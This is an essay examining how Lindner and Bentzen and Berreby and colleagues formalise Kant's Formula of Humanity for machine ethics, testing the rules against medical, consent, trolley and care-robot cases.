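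The trouble probably starts with Lindner and Bentzen's definition of an end. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an end is usually something we try to bring about, such as losing weight, but humanity is not an end in that sense. It is first of all a limit on how we pursue our other ends, and also something to develop, as a pianist develops their playing. Lindner and Bentzen count a person as an end if that person benefits from something the agent is trying to bring about, so someone who neglects their talents for a pleasant life still counts as treating themselves as an end.

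### A second encoding of the same formula

*A Declarative Modular Framework for Representing and Applying Ethical Principles* (Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia, 2017) encodes the Formula of Humanity in answer set programming, the method Ganascia had earlier used for his programs about lying. Its version is a single rule that makes an action impermissible if it leads to an event that involves at least one person and is not an aim of the action.

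They tested it on a doctor who has to choose among three experimental treatments for a harrowing disease. For every 100 patients, the results are:

| Treatment | Cured | Die | Unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha | 15 | 20 | 65 |
| Beta | 30 | 25 | 45 |
| Gamma | 50 | 30 | 20 |

With Gamma, 30 of the cured patients survive only because they receive organs from the 30 who died. The doctor aims to cure, and the program forbids all three treatments.

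Gamma seems to use the dead in a way that Alpha and Beta do not, but the rule can't show this. Lindner and Bentzen's Reading 1 could show it if the model recorded only how each patient is affected by the outcome. The deaths under Gamma help to cure other patients, while those under Alpha and Beta are side effects. Someone would still have to write the doctor's goals carefully, because if they include a hoped-for cure for every patient, everyone counts as an end, including those who die, and the rule permits Gamma.

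Berreby and colleagues' rule is too strict in some cases. It would forbid a harmless treatment that cured 99 patients and left one as ill as before, because leaving that patient unchanged also involves a person and is not the doctor's aim. The rule is also too lenient, because it doesn't require the aim to be good for anyone. If a doctor poisoned 100 patients and the program listed killing them as the aim, the rule would permit it, though the framework has a separate rule against killing. Lindner and Bentzen avoid this result because under their definition, a person doesn't count as an end if one of the agent's goals harms them.

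Like *Rightful Machines*, Berreby and colleagues object to labelling killings as intentional by hand, and they want to shift the burden of moral reasoning "from the programmer to the program itself." In their framework, though, the programmer still has to enter the aim of each action. They acknowledge that the framework handles intentions only implicitly and plan to work on this.

### Consent and attitude

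Kant explains that the false promise is wrong because the lender "cannot possibly agree" to the borrower's way of behaving, and so cannot share the end of the action. This explanation doesn't mention benefits. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several accounts that start from Kant's remark. On Korsgaard's account, the lender can't share the borrower's end because the borrower's lie prevents her from choosing whether to contribute to it. On O'Neill's account, people use someone merely as a means if that person cannot consent, as when deception or coercion takes away any real chance to refuse.

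Lindner and Bentzen's models don't represent what Alice knows or whether she can refuse, so their rule can be too strict or too lenient. Suppose Bob tells Alice that the flowers are meant to cheer up Celia, and Alice gladly takes part. Neither Korsgaard nor O'Neill would have reason to object, but the rule still forbids the gift if Bob's only goal is Celia's happiness. Now suppose Bob tells Alice that the shop has closed, so that she won't buy cigarettes. His goal is her health, so the rule permits the lie, although she has no chance to refuse.

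A programmer could add a variable for consent, but it would be hard to know when to use it. A jogger who has collapsed can't consent to resuscitation, and nobody thinks the passerby who helps him acts wrongly. Philosophers also disagree about whether you treat your sister-in-law merely as a means if you lie to her to keep your wife's birthday party a surprise.

Whether someone consents to an act also depends on how the act is described. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, a repairer tricks a customer into authorizing expensive work on a refrigerator. The customer agrees to the repair but not to being deceived. Similarly, Alice agrees to lend Bob $100 but not to hand over $100 that he will never repay. Whether she shares Bob's end likewise depends on which end is described. She might share his ultimate end, such as curing cancer, but not his more immediate end of getting her money for good.

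Anscombe's problem therefore returns, but in a milder form, because we can ask which facts would have changed Alice's mind about the loan. She would want to know that Bob won't repay her, but not where he was born. The universal law test offers no such guidance, which helps explain why Timmons used the Formula of Humanity to decide what belongs in a maxim.

Other accounts focus on the agent. On Parfit's rough definition, we treat someone merely as a means if we use them and regard them as a mere tool, whom we would treat in whatever way best suited our aims. He imagines a gangster who sees a barista this way but only buys a coffee from her. Parfit thinks the gangster treats her merely as a means but does nothing wrong. In Lindner and Bentzen's model, the purchase is wrong unless the buyer has her earnings among his goals, so it is equally wrong for an ordinary customer who is thinking only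 about coffee. The two customers differ in what they *would* do to the barista if it suited them, but the model does not represent this difference.

Pauline Kleingeld's account would be even harder to program. On her view, an agent uses someone merely as a means if the agent does not, as a matter of moral principle, make the use conditional on the person's actual consent. To apply this, we would have to know the agent's maxim, the principle on which the agent acts. On Fahmy's account, using someone is wrong when it violates a duty owed to them. A machine would then need a list of duties, which the formula was supposed to provide.

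The causal model also counts more acts as using people than some philosophers do. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an usher at a concert pushes a spectator aside to reach a child who is about to fall from a balcony. The push affects the spectator and helps to save the child, so the spectator is a means even under Reading 1, and the rule forbids the rescue. The philosopher Samuel Kerstein holds that we use someone only if we intend their presence or participation to contribute to our end. The usher would have preferred the spectator not to be there, so on Kerstein's definition she doesn't use the spectator.

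In at least one case, though, the model does better than Parfit's account. Parfit suggests that we don't treat people merely as means if we take care to use them only in ways they could rationally consent to. Suppose a bystander opens a trapdoor and drops a pedestrian in front of a train, which hits him and stops before it reaches five other people. The pedestrian might have sufficient reason to consent, since his death saves five lives, so Parfit's account might not count this as treating him merely as a means. Many people find that hard to accept. In Lindner and Bentzen's model, the collision with the pedestrian causes the rescue and no goal benefits him, so the rule forbids the bystander's action on both readings.

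### Deciding what affects a person

Olson objects that Lindner and Bentzen base moral evaluation on an "informal and subjective notion of affect." The suicide case supports him, because the verdict depends on whether relief from pain can affect a dead man positively. Olson's own proofs depend on background facts that somebody has to choose, but we can investigate whether those are true, for example by asking lenders whether they would still believe a promise if everyone lied. To decide whether something affects Bob positively, we instead need a view about what is good for him.

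Sometimes we can ask the person concerned. Alice, for example, knows whether the flowers made her happy. But the programmer also has to decide whose answers count, because the rule protects only those on the list of patients. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that philosophers disagree about whether Kant's formula covers human embryos, people in a persistent vegetative state, or chimpanzees.

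Lindner and Bentzen could reply that they don't claim to have interpreted Kant correctly. They hope people will use their theory to compare moral views about delicate cases, and it seems well suited to that. Two people who disagree about Bob's suicide could write down their models and find that they differ only about whether relief can benefit him.

They also hope to use it in care robots, where nobody may be around to compare models. Suppose a robot can give a confused patient a sedative at night. The rule permits the sedative if the programmer writes the goal as calming the patient and records that calm is good for her, but forbids it if the programmer writes the goal as a quiet ward and records only that quiet is good for the staff.
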